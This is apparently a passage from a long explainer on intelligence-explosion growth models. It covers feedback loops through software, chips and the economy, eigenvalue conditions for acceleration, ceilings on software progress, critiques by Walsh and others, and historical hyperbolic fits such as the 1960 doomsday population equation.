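The feedback loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, but not at medicine, management or politics. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. Their condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate includes only the narrow capabilities.

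Suppose the laboratory's algorithmic efficiency follows the earlier curve with p = 1.2, which starts with an 8-month doubling and reaches infinity at month 62. Suppose also that the first doubling adds 10 points to a score of broad ability, and that each later doubling adds 80 percent as many points as the one before. Broad ability then rises by 1.25 points a month during the first doubling, 1.15 during the second and 1.06 during the third. Its growth keeps slowing, and its total gain approaches a limit of 50 points as efficiency goes to infinity.

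Broad ability could lag like this if it depends on data that better algorithms can't supply. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI might surpass human researchers at tuning algorithms before it surpasses them at work where success is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to favour software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answers.

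Narrow progress might not stay separate from broad progress. A narrow system optimizing its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it, which would quickly improve many other abilities. Nobody has measured how much narrow progress carries over to other abilities. Good's conclusion was about broad ability, so an explosion in algorithmic efficiency alone wouldn't establish it.

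## Add the loops through chips and the economy

A software intelligence explosion happens, by definition, on a fixed stock of chips. But a laboratory with better AI could use it to design better chips, or sell access to it and buy more chips with the money. Each creates another feedback loop. When loops feed one another, growth can accelerate even if no single loop would make it accelerate alone.

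### Software, chip design and chip factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and everything else except the chips. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). The better chips then run more and better AI researchers. In the chip production loop, robots do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories.

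They expect AI to automate software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can collect the training data for it from their own staff. Chip researchers outside those companies often pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship, and they need physical experiments to test ideas. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

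In a rough research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the same authors estimate the returns to research, r, for each loop. Their odds leave out regulation and other human decisions that could slow progress:

| Loop | Main delay | r | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 1.2 (range 0.4–3.6) | 50% |
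| Chip technology | Many months to print a new stock of chips | About 4, before a further cut | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | Above 1 | 80% |

The chip technology figure starts from historical data, in which each doubling of all inputs to hardware research produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The paper lowers this to three because AI would supply only the thinking, which it assumes is 60 percent of the inputs. It then doubles the three to six, because better chips make AI more capable as well as more plentiful, and reduces that to four because easy improvements run out. The further cut, which the paper doesn't quantify, allows for experts who think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. Without the doubling, the same calculation gives about two.

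For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is about 1 before robot technology improves and above 1 when it does. Scarce raw materials could lower r, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

On these estimates, either chip loop would probably accelerate alone. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for the software and chip technology loops combined, and at 90 percent for all three loops. If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one accelerated would be 82.5 percent. Their estimate of 75 percent is lower, which makes sense because the loops share weaknesses. For example, every loop is weak if extra intelligence contributes little to research.

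### Two loops that need each other

Suppose the imaginary laboratory shares its AI with a chip designer. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and H the computing power of each chip, both starting at 1, and keep the number of chips fixed. AI labour is then proportional to A·H. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.9 in both sectors, Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = k·A^0.6·H^0.5

dH/dt = k·H^0.6·A^0.5

If chips never improve, software has a growth exponent p of 0.6, so each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last and growth is slower than exponential. The same is true of chips if software never improves.

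The four exponents form a matrix of elasticities:

| Effect of a 1 percent rise in | On the rate of software progress | On the rate of chip progress |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Chip performance | 0.5% | 0.6% |

If efficiency and chip performance both rise by 1 percent, software progress speeds up by 1.1 percent, with 0.6 percent from the better software and 0.5 percent from the better chips. Chip progress speeds up by the same amount. This 1.1 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the same kind of number that Burtsev used for laboratories that share improvements. Because the rates of progress rise by a larger percentage than the levels do, the percentage growth rates keep rising. When the two sectors advance together, both follow the growth law with p = 1.1.

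With k = 0.1 per year, the levels are:

| Years from now | One sector improves alone | Both improve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 90 | 45 | 10^10 |
| 100 | 56 | no finite value |

The sectors don't have to start at the same level. If chips were ten times ahead, software would grow about eight times as fast as chips in percentage terms, so the gap would close.

The two sectors have to help each other. When each sector's effect on itself is 0.6, the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 only if the two cross-effects multiply to more than 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. In the example they multiply to 0.25. If better chips sped up software research but better software did nothing for chip research, the product would be zero, and the largest eigenvalue would stay at 0.6 however much the chips helped.

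To combine loops, Davidson and colleagues add the loops' values of r and check whether the total exceeds 1. Each sector in the example has an r of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so the total is 1.11. This shortcut agrees with the eigenvalue because both sectors use the same AI labour.

### A network of sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, presents a general model of this kind with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research and automation in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns.

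Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition for AI using a matrix that covers everything that accumulates, including algorithmic efficiency, data, and the chips for training, experiments and AI researchers. Each entry is the percentage by which one item accumulates faster when the stock of another rises by 1 percent. Algorithmic efficiency shows self-sustaining acceleration if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1.

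Calibrating the model requires the share of income that goes to workers, the strength of diminishing returns in each kind of research, and the share of tasks that AI performs. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that explosive growth requires AI to do only 13 percent of tasks, if it does the same share in every sector.

That threshold is surprisingly low. If workers earn 60 percent of income and owners of machines and other capital earn 40 percent, automating 13 percent of the workers' tasks would raise capital's share only to about 48 percent. Doubling all capital would then raise output by 39 percent, far too little for growth to explode through production alone. The low threshold therefore depends on automation also speeding up research on algorithms, chips and other technology.

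The effect of automation depends heavily on which tasks AI takes over. Diminishing returns have been much weaker in hardware research than elsewhere, so automating a task there moves the economy several times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

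Growth would also speed up before the economy reached the threshold. In the calibrated model, automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate. This is because, in Jones's theory, technology eventually grows by 2/(1 − p) percent a year if the number of researchers grows by 2 percent a year. That rate rises from 4 percent when p = 0.5 to 20 percent when p = 0.9. An economy just short of the threshold could therefore grow very fast, and one just past it could still take many decades to reach the singularity, as Davidson and colleagues point out.

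The 13 percent figure assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. If tasks are complements, the ones left to people become a bottleneck, and an eigenvalue that starts above 1 can fall below 1. Davidson and colleagues conclude that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

That requires more than automating 13 percent of tasks once. Even steady automation produced only exponential growth in Aghion and colleagues' model. Anyone who uses the 13 percent or the six years as a forecast also needs to explain why bottlenecks would be weak or automation unusually fast.

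Trammell and Korinek reviewed the wider literature and consider it a robust result that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not produce it alone.

### How much revenue would have to add

The economic loop can also run through a single company, where better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues regard it as self-evident that this already happens, but they leave economic loops out of their calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because the larger loops are slower.

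Their condition with economic loops is a sum, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the total exceeds 1:

core loop + loops through training chips and data + loops through research chips

Their earlier figures give a rough estimate of how much the economic loops would have to contribute. With r = 1, a productivity gain of 9 percent per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and an elasticity of capability to efficiency of 6.5, the core loop contributes 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. That leaves about 0.4 for the economic loops to bring the total to 1.

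Suppose a company always spends the same share of its revenue on chips, and chips account for half of its research effort. Leave out the effect of extra data, and assume that larger training runs raise capability as much as equal gains in efficiency. Revenue would then have to rise by about 4.3 percent for each point on the index, because

6.5 × 0.043 × (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.42

The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs, and the 0.5 represents more computing power for research. If revenue rose by more than about 15 percent per point, larger training runs would be enough even if algorithms never improved.

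The economy as a whole has grown far less than 4.3 percent per point. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, so growth at that rate would have nearly doubled GDP. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to American GDP over ten years. If he is right, the loop through GDP will remain very weak.

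One AI company could meet the requirement much more easily. But its revenue also grows when more customers discover a product that hasn't improved, and this growth shouldn't count as feedback from capability. The calculation assumes that the company can buy more chips without pushing up their price. A single company may do that by taking a larger share of the supply, but the whole industry can't unless factories make more chips.

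### Factories, money and delay

The usual objection to these larger loops is that chip factories take years to build. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many chips as already exist would take about a year. If a factory takes three years to build, only two rounds of factory building fit into the six years of the simulation, so most of the acceleration would have to come from better software and better chips.

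AI labour would still grow in the meantime. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that AI chip production doubles roughly every year. On that trend, if there were enough chips to run 270 million AI workers one year, there would be enough for about 540 million the next.

The effect of a delay is easy to add to the two-sector example. Suppose each sector benefits only from the level the other had reached five years earlier:

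| Years from now | No delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 1,024 | about 150 |
| 90 | 10^10 | about 68,000 |
| 100 | no finite value | about 530,000 |

The delay removes the singularity, as Ord's theorem about cycles implies, and a thousandfold gain takes 64 years instead of 50. But growth still accelerates without limit, because the eigenvalue is still 1.1. A 1 percent improvement in chips speeds up software progress by the same 0.5 percent, but with a five-year delay. If the eigenvalue were 0.9, growth would be slower than exponential with or without the delay. A fixed delay therefore doesn't change the condition for acceleration.

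Financing can change the timing or the condition. If companies invested half as large a share of their revenue in chips, reaching any given level would take at most twice as long, and the condition would stay the same. But the condition becomes harder to meet if investment grows more slowly than revenue. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of electrical power or capital could limit the growth of computing. If a 1 percent rise in revenue led to only 0.5 percent more chips, the company in the earlier calculation would need about 8.5 percent more revenue per point instead of 4.3 percent.

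Investors can also pay for chips before the revenue arrives, which shortens the delay. Potlogea and Ho report that their model of AI and growth supports much larger investments than companies were making, and that it produces surges in growth more easily than they expected. But factories take time to build however much investors spend, and ordering more chips is of little use without the power stations to run them.

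The delays might shrink as AI and robots improve. Davidson and colleagues point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which shows that small computers, in this case brains, can be copied very quickly. They add that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and that chips that can might take longer to make.

Davidson and colleagues describe three courses they find fairly plausible. In the gradual one, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress without the chip production loop. Because of delays, all three loops together start at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024, but they eventually bring doubling times of months or less. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid explosion and then slows, and the chip loops slowly take over. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months and shortens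 the delays in making chips, so the other loops speed up before progress noticeably slows. The gradual and bumpy courses would still lead to machines well beyond human ability, but only after long delays and a large expansion of industry. Davidson and colleagues think strategists have given these two courses relatively little attention.

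## Find where the growth would stop

No feedback loop through software, chips or factories can speed up forever, because chips need matter and energy, which are finite. Forethought notes that even Kurzweil found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. An equation that reaches infinity at year 10 must therefore stop matching actual growth before then, and the important question is how far growth gets by that point.

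Doublings are a convenient unit for that distance. A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings, so someone who claims only that much growth doesn't need to know whether the ceiling is at 20 doublings or 200.

### How a ceiling bends the curve

To add a ceiling K to the growth law, multiply the rate of progress by a damping term that falls to zero as the level approaches K. The exponential and hyperbolic equations become:

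dA/dt = k·A·(1 − A/K)

dA/dt = k·A²·(1 − A/K)

While A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and has almost no effect. The table starts the imaginary laboratory at level 1, with k = 0.1 per year and a ceiling of 100:

| Years from now | Exponential | Exponential with ceiling | Hyperbola | Hyperbola with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2 | 1.97 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 10 | 8.2 |
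| 10 | 2.72 | 2.67 | no finite value | 28 |
| 11 | 3.00 | 2.95 | – | 99.8 |
| 46 | 99 | 50 | – | 100 |
| 100 | 22,026 | 99.6 | – | 100 |

Both damped curves are S-shaped, but the hyperbola climbs from level 10 to level 90 in 16 months, while the exponential takes 44 years.

The two curves also slow down differently. The exponential's percentage growth rate falls from the start, though imperceptibly at first, while the hyperbola's rises until the level reaches half the ceiling. For any exponent p above 1, the percentage rate peaks when the level is (p − 1)/p of the ceiling. With p = 1.2, that is one sixth of the ceiling, or about 2.6 doublings below it.

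In Jones's equation, diminishing returns slow progress but never end it. Ord regards this as a by-product of the simple power law the equation uses. In a real system, progress could level off as the system approaches perfection, or long before that, if its size and complexity make it harder to improve.

### Limits on the level and limits on the rate

In his paper for Forethought, Ord lists several places where the level could stop rising:

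- Intelligence itself has limits. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn facts, could lose a sufficiently unfair game, and couldn't predict some chaotic systems.
- Resources run out. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
- The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm.
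- Training data may lack information about some skills, especially those that people can't put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stall it early.

Ord warns that an intelligence explosion could end well short of the first of these limits. People who discuss it often assume that it would end only there, and so treat the resulting machine as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Two explosions could also end at different levels. A new kind of chip or algorithm would raise some limits, and Burtsev likewise treats the point where self-amplification ends as a feature of one research paradigm.

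Other limits apply to the rate of progress. Suppose the laboratory with p = 2 can't add more than one unit a year. It hits that limit at level 3.2, in year 7, then grows linearly and reaches level 100 in year 104. If instead its growth rate can't exceed 100 percent a year, it hits the limit at level 10, in year 9, then grows exponentially and reaches level 100 in year 11. In both cases the level still eventually passes every finite value.

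Expansion into space combines the two kinds of limit. More stars would raise the ceiling on resources, but only slowly. A civilisation that spread in all directions at a constant speed would control a volume that grew as the cube of time, which corresponds to p = 2/3 in the growth law and is slower than an exponential.

### Four phases

Ord divides the path he expects into phases, which he numbers from 0 to 3. The last column applies them to the laboratory with p = 1.2, a three-month floor on each doubling and a ceiling about thirty doublings up:

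| Phase | What happens | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human researchers set a steady exponential pace | Efficiency doubles every 8 months |
| 1 | Automation shortens the cycle, so growth is super-exponential | Eight doublings in about 41 months, each faster than the last |
| 2 | The cycle can't get shorter, so growth is exponential at machine speed | A doubling every 3 months, for up to five years |
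| 3 | The level approaches its ceiling | Growth slows and stops near a billionfold gain |

Even in phase 1, the growth rate rises more slowly towards the end, so a forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to the early part of that phase would have predicted a singularity that never happened.

Not every explosion would go through all four phases. The laboratory would have almost no phase 2 if the ceiling were ten doublings up, and would go almost directly from human-speed progress to the plateau if it were three doublings up.

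### How far software could improve

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate the ceiling. It simulates a company that has just automated all its AI research, meaning that it can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's chips stay fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between chips and labour is 1.

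Three inputs drive most of the results:

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | about 10 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in thinking, because researchers get in one another's way and the number of chips for experiments doesn't grow. Surveys of AI researchers implied a speed-up of 10 to 28 times, and a simple economic model gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate to be cautious, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

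The estimate of the distance to the ceiling starts with the human brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10^24 calculations. If training the automated researcher takes 10^28, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient, so software has at least that much room to improve. The estimate's full range is a factor of 100 to a million.

They then estimate how much better than a human a learner could be. The brain gets far too little experience for its number of connections by the rules for training neural networks, and correcting this might make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. Human AI experts also spend only a fraction of their lives studying relevant material, so more focused study might add another factor of 3 to 10. Better teaching material could help too. These are guesses, and the brain may not follow the same rules as neural networks.

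The total of 6 to 16 factors of ten corresponds to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. Each year equals four doublings in the simulation, so the ceiling is 24 to 64 doublings away.

Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress starts to slow once r drops below 1. If r starts at 1.2, that happens after one sixth of the doublings, and if it starts at 3.6, after 72 percent of them. They acknowledge that this straight-line decline could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early for lack of large experiments, or stay high until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

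Growth accelerates only slightly in the central case. Before automation, software doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the doubling time to 11 days. With r = 1.2 and a ceiling 40 doublings away, the pace then rises by about 15 percent, peaks after seven doublings, and declines. Software doubles about 25 times in the first year, compared with 32 times under exponential growth at the initial 11-day doubling time.

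Even so, 25 doublings equal about six years of software progress at the old rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so that is about three years of AI progress overall. Most of the time saved comes from the initial speed-up, and very little from self-sustaining acceleration.

Their full set of simulations draws each input from its range and gives these probabilities:

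| Total AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

The more likely outcome would still be a large jump, since only three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. The jump would also start from systems that already matched human researchers. Ten years' worth of progress requires a distant ceiling and returns that stay high most of the way there. Thirty years' worth would require about 30 factors of ten, or a new paradigm that the model leaves out.

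Adding the time needed to retrain models changes these results by at most about two percentage points. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17 to 32 percent. But that version also assumes higher returns and a more distant ceiling.

The ceiling remains the weakest input. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its two authors agreed that a critic could fairly ask for a much wider range of ceilings, which would make very dramatic explosions more probable. That range would also include nearer ceilings. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, for instance, doubt that an explosion would last for more than one factor of ten. By contrast, the median forecast in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, is faster than roughly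 80 percent of the simulations.

### Whether speed or intelligence explodes

A count of software doublings measures how much work machines could do, but not how intelligent they would become. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the outside universe seems to slow down. If it adds more inhabitants, each is as intelligent as before. People outside see activity that soon becomes too fast to follow and may come to look like random noise. Computing power could therefore explode without anyone observing an explosion of intelligence.

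Hutter also considered whether intelligence has an upper bound. One formal measure scores an agent from 0 to 1 by how well it achieves goals across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, gets the highest possible score. Machines could approach that score but not exceed it, and an agent that scored 0.25 would be less than two doublings away.

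As with the time between failures, the choice of measure can create a singularity here. Suppose a chess score I rises steadily to 1, the score for perfect play. The same progress measured as 1/(1 − I) grows to infinity, though Hutter thought the original scale more plausible.

The best reply is in Hutter's own paper. A bound keeps the gap between machines and people small only if people are already close to it, and he doubted that they are. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, with no sign that the series ends with us. Near the top of the scale, a tiny advantage might also decide who survives or holds power, much as a split second decides a race. Speed also matters for the slower humans outside the software society, who would have to compete with it for resources if it expanded by turning more matter into computers.

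*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) argues for a stricter limit. A machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's code and knows that its mathematical claims are true. Under the paper's formal assumptions, the new machine then can't be more intelligent than its designer, although machines that collaborate on a design might escape this limit. The premise fits hand-built reasoning systems better than neural networks, because developers train neural networks without knowing in advance which of their answers will be correct.

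### Walsh's case against a singularity

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) argued that growth would falter for several reasons at once. He defined the singularity as the point where a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially, soon exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. He still expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but thought we might have to do much of the programming "painfully ourselves".

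One of Toby Walsh's six arguments that a singularity may never happen is that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess, so faster hardware isn't enough. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answers that an AI might also develop better ways of representing problems, which would improve the quality of its thinking as well as its speed. That is possible, but speed alone doesn't guarantee it.

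Walsh also argues that nothing makes human intelligence a natural tipping point. This is a good point, but an intelligence explosion doesn't need a tipping point at the human level. It needs AI that contributes enough to AI research, and AI could do that while still being worse than people at many other things.

Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that doing a task well differs from improving one's ability to learn. He observed that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but those systems hadn't improved deep learning. That was a fair description in 2016, but Forethought notes that researchers have since used AI to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, write code for new AI systems and run experiments that improve them. The distinction still matters, because such help may be too weak to sustain an acceleration.

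Walsh's argument from diminishing returns directly concerns the ceiling. Like McDermott, he pointed to a series in which each gain is half the one before. If the first gain is 50 percent, the system never more than doubles its intelligence. But Walsh offered no measurements to show that gains would shrink that fast.

The last two arguments are that intelligence may have limits, perhaps not far above ours, and that some problems are too complex for any computer. Walsh admitted that we have no reason to think humans are near the limit. He also granted that AI often gets by with approximate solutions, though he expected some problems to be too hard even to approximate. Neither argument includes an estimate of how many doublings remain.

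*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) responds to Walsh point by point and compares his arguments with similar ones from Yampolskiy's earlier work, which also considered the evidence for an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy concluded that a singularity might not happen but leaned towards thinking it would. The two agree on more than their titles suggest, because Walsh was arguing against runaway exponential growth. If Walsh is right about that, machines could still far surpass people, but later and with more human effort.

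### Ceilings of three doublings and of ten

Return to the laboratory with p = 1.2, whose first doubling of efficiency takes 8 months when no ceiling slows it. Put the ceiling at 8 times the starting level, which is close to Erdil and Barnett's single factor of ten, or at 1,024 times, which is still far below Davidson and Houlden's lowest estimate. With the damping term (1 − A/K), the laboratory needs this many months:

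| Gain in efficiency | No ceiling | Ceiling at three doublings | Ceiling at ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 15 | 21 | 15 |
| 7-fold | 20 | 38 | 20 |
| 100-fold | 37 | never | 38 |
| 1,000-fold | 46 | never | 59 |
| Million-fold | 58 | never | never |
| Every finite level | 62 | never | never |

With the ceiling at three doublings, percentage growth starts to slow before the first doubling is complete. The laboratory ends up with almost eight times as much AI labour on the same chips. That could be worth a great deal of money, and could be a strategic advantage if rivals lacked it. But it can't take machines from roughly human ability to far beyond it, unless this modest increase in labour leads to the discovery of a much better kind of AI. In this case, even the mildest version of the singularity argument depends on something else, such as more chips.

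A ceiling of ten doublings leaves just enough room for a thousandfold gain in efficiency within five years, but rules out a millionfold or infinite gain. The ceiling no longer rules out leaving human intelligence far behind, but whether a thousandfold gain would do that depends on what the extra labour can discover.

The laboratory would soon notice the nearer ceiling, because its first doubling would take just under 10 months and its second would take 11. It would not notice the farther ceiling for years, because the first six doublings would take 35.3 months instead of 34.9, a difference too small to detect in any real record of AI progress.

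## Compare the curve with the historical and current record

In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to the history of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Few growth laws with a finite-time singularity have been tested for so long. The curve matched about two thousand years of estimates and stayed close to the actual population for three more decades, then diverged widely from it.

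### The population that should have become infinite

In most species, crowding slows growth because more individuals compete for the same food. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot thought that people might be different. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting itself. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the population N:

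dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the growth law with p = 1 + 1/k. They fitted its solution to 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The fitted k of 0.99 makes p almost exactly 2, and 0.87 of the way through 2026 is 13 November. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent, and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years.

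They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The equation did less well when extended into the past, putting the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They joked that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), some commentators took the paper as a tongue-in-cheek response to fears of overpopulation.

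The table compares the equation with United Nations figures, in billions of people at the middle of each year:

| Year | Equation | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

The last United Nations figure is a projection for 1 July, taken from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). At the projected growth rate, the population would still be about 8.3 billion on 13 November. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a slightly lower 8.2 billion for July.

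The equation held up for a long time. Stuart Umpleby lists two follow-ups in the journal *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. Sources disagree about when the equation failed. IBTimes UK says that population began to fall behind around 1993. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* puts the break around 2000. The equation and the actual population were so close in the mid-1990s that small differences between data sets can move the crossing by several years.

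The equation's failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate than in the population totals. The equation required population to grow by 1.6 percent a year in 1963 and 3 percent a year in 1994. Actual growth peaked at 2.28 percent in 1963, as Statistics Times' *World population* (2025) reports, and then declined. Judged by totals alone, the equation appeared to succeed for another thirty years, because population had risen above the curve and the curve took that long to catch up.

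A close fit didn't settle the date. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that an infinity around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits the data reasonably well. That value of k lowers p only to about 1.85. The paper's sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, also gets a reasonable fit after adding a term that slows growth as population rises. The original margin of five and a half years therefore applied only if the equation was right.

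### Why people and ideas once accelerated together

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for this kind of growth in 1993. In his model, as Sandberg describes it, output per person stays at subsistence level, so better technology supports more people instead of making them richer. A larger population also contains more people with good ideas, so technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to population L. Since the number of people that technology can support rises as a fixed power of its level, population grows at a rate proportional to L too:

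dL/dt = c·L²

This is p = 2 again, close to what von Foerster and his colleagues had found by curve fitting. Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates covering the past million years and found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations had faster technological change. This comparison tests the mechanism as well as the shape of one curve.

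The mechanism also explains how the acceleration could end. Once incomes rose well above subsistence and birth rates fell, better technology no longer produced proportionately more people. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the slowdown in population growth as the cancellation of the singularity, and suggests that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. The failed forecast shows that a feedback loop can break well before growth approaches infinity, but this is only partly reassuring, because a different loop need not break in the same way.

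Growth that never becomes hyperbolic can also fit the long record. Sandberg reports that Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over the last two million years with three exponential modes, one each for hunting, farming and industry. Their doubling times were 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. Output grew at a steady percentage rate within each mode, and the change to the next mode was fairly rapid. He found that a hyperbola fitted worse than a sum of exponentials.

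Hanson thought that a new growth mode might begin during the 21st century. If it sped up growth by as much as the last two did, the world economy would double every nine to sixteen days. But output never becomes infinite in his model, and during each mode an observer would measure the constant growth rate that sceptics expect.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The median simulated path reached infinity in 2047. Roodman thought this showed that the long-run growth process was unstable, so it could lead to collapse as well as explosion. He didn't take the date as a literal forecast. In recent decades output, like population, has grown more slowly than such a curve would suggest.

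William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) looks for early signs of a singularity in modern data rather than extending a long-run curve. It argues that rapid growth in computing makes the whole economy accelerate only if information can easily replace other inputs. If it can, capital's share of income should rise and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus found some movement in capital's share but no acceleration in productivity growth, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

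These results are compatible. Kremer and Roodman studied thousands of years in which growth rates rose enormously, while Nordhaus studied decades in which they did not. His tests, which predate the widespread use of large language models, are evidence against an acceleration already under way in the economy at that time, but they can't rule out one that starts later.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

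Kurzweil claimed that technology grows as a double exponential, which never reaches infinity. In the model that Sandberg attributes to him, knowledge W makes computers faster, and faster computers add to knowledge. With constant resources, this gives exponential growth. Kurzweil then assumed that the resources for computing also grow exponentially:

dW/dt = c·e^(gt)·W

With c = 0.1 and g = 0.02, knowledge initially grows by 10 percent a year. The growth rate reaches about 20 percent a year after 35 years and 40 percent after 70. It keeps rising without limit but is finite at any given time.

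Sandberg asks why resources should grow at a fixed rate when knowledge is transforming the economy that pays for them. If more knowledge brought even slightly more resources, the equation would behave like the growth law with p above 1 and reach infinity in finite time. Kurzweil's double exponential therefore depends on the assumption that resources grow independently of knowledge. We can't tell from a chart of past progress whether growing resources were an outside cause of that progress or were themselves increased by it.

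The best-known criticism concerns Kurzweil's evidence that major changes are arriving ever faster. Theodore Modis had collected turning points in evolution and human history from various sources, and found that a very large S-shaped curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway along it. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major changes was doubling every decade. Sandberg recounts that Modis objected to Kurzweil's method, his assumption of accelerating growth, and the fact that the data weren't independent.

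Lists of milestones are also biased toward recent events, because we know more about them and they seem more dramatic. Suppose a historian lists one turning point from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from a century ago and one from a decade ago. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so the series seems to be heading for a singularity in the year the historian is writing. A historian in 1800 who chose events by the same rule would have found a singularity in 1800.

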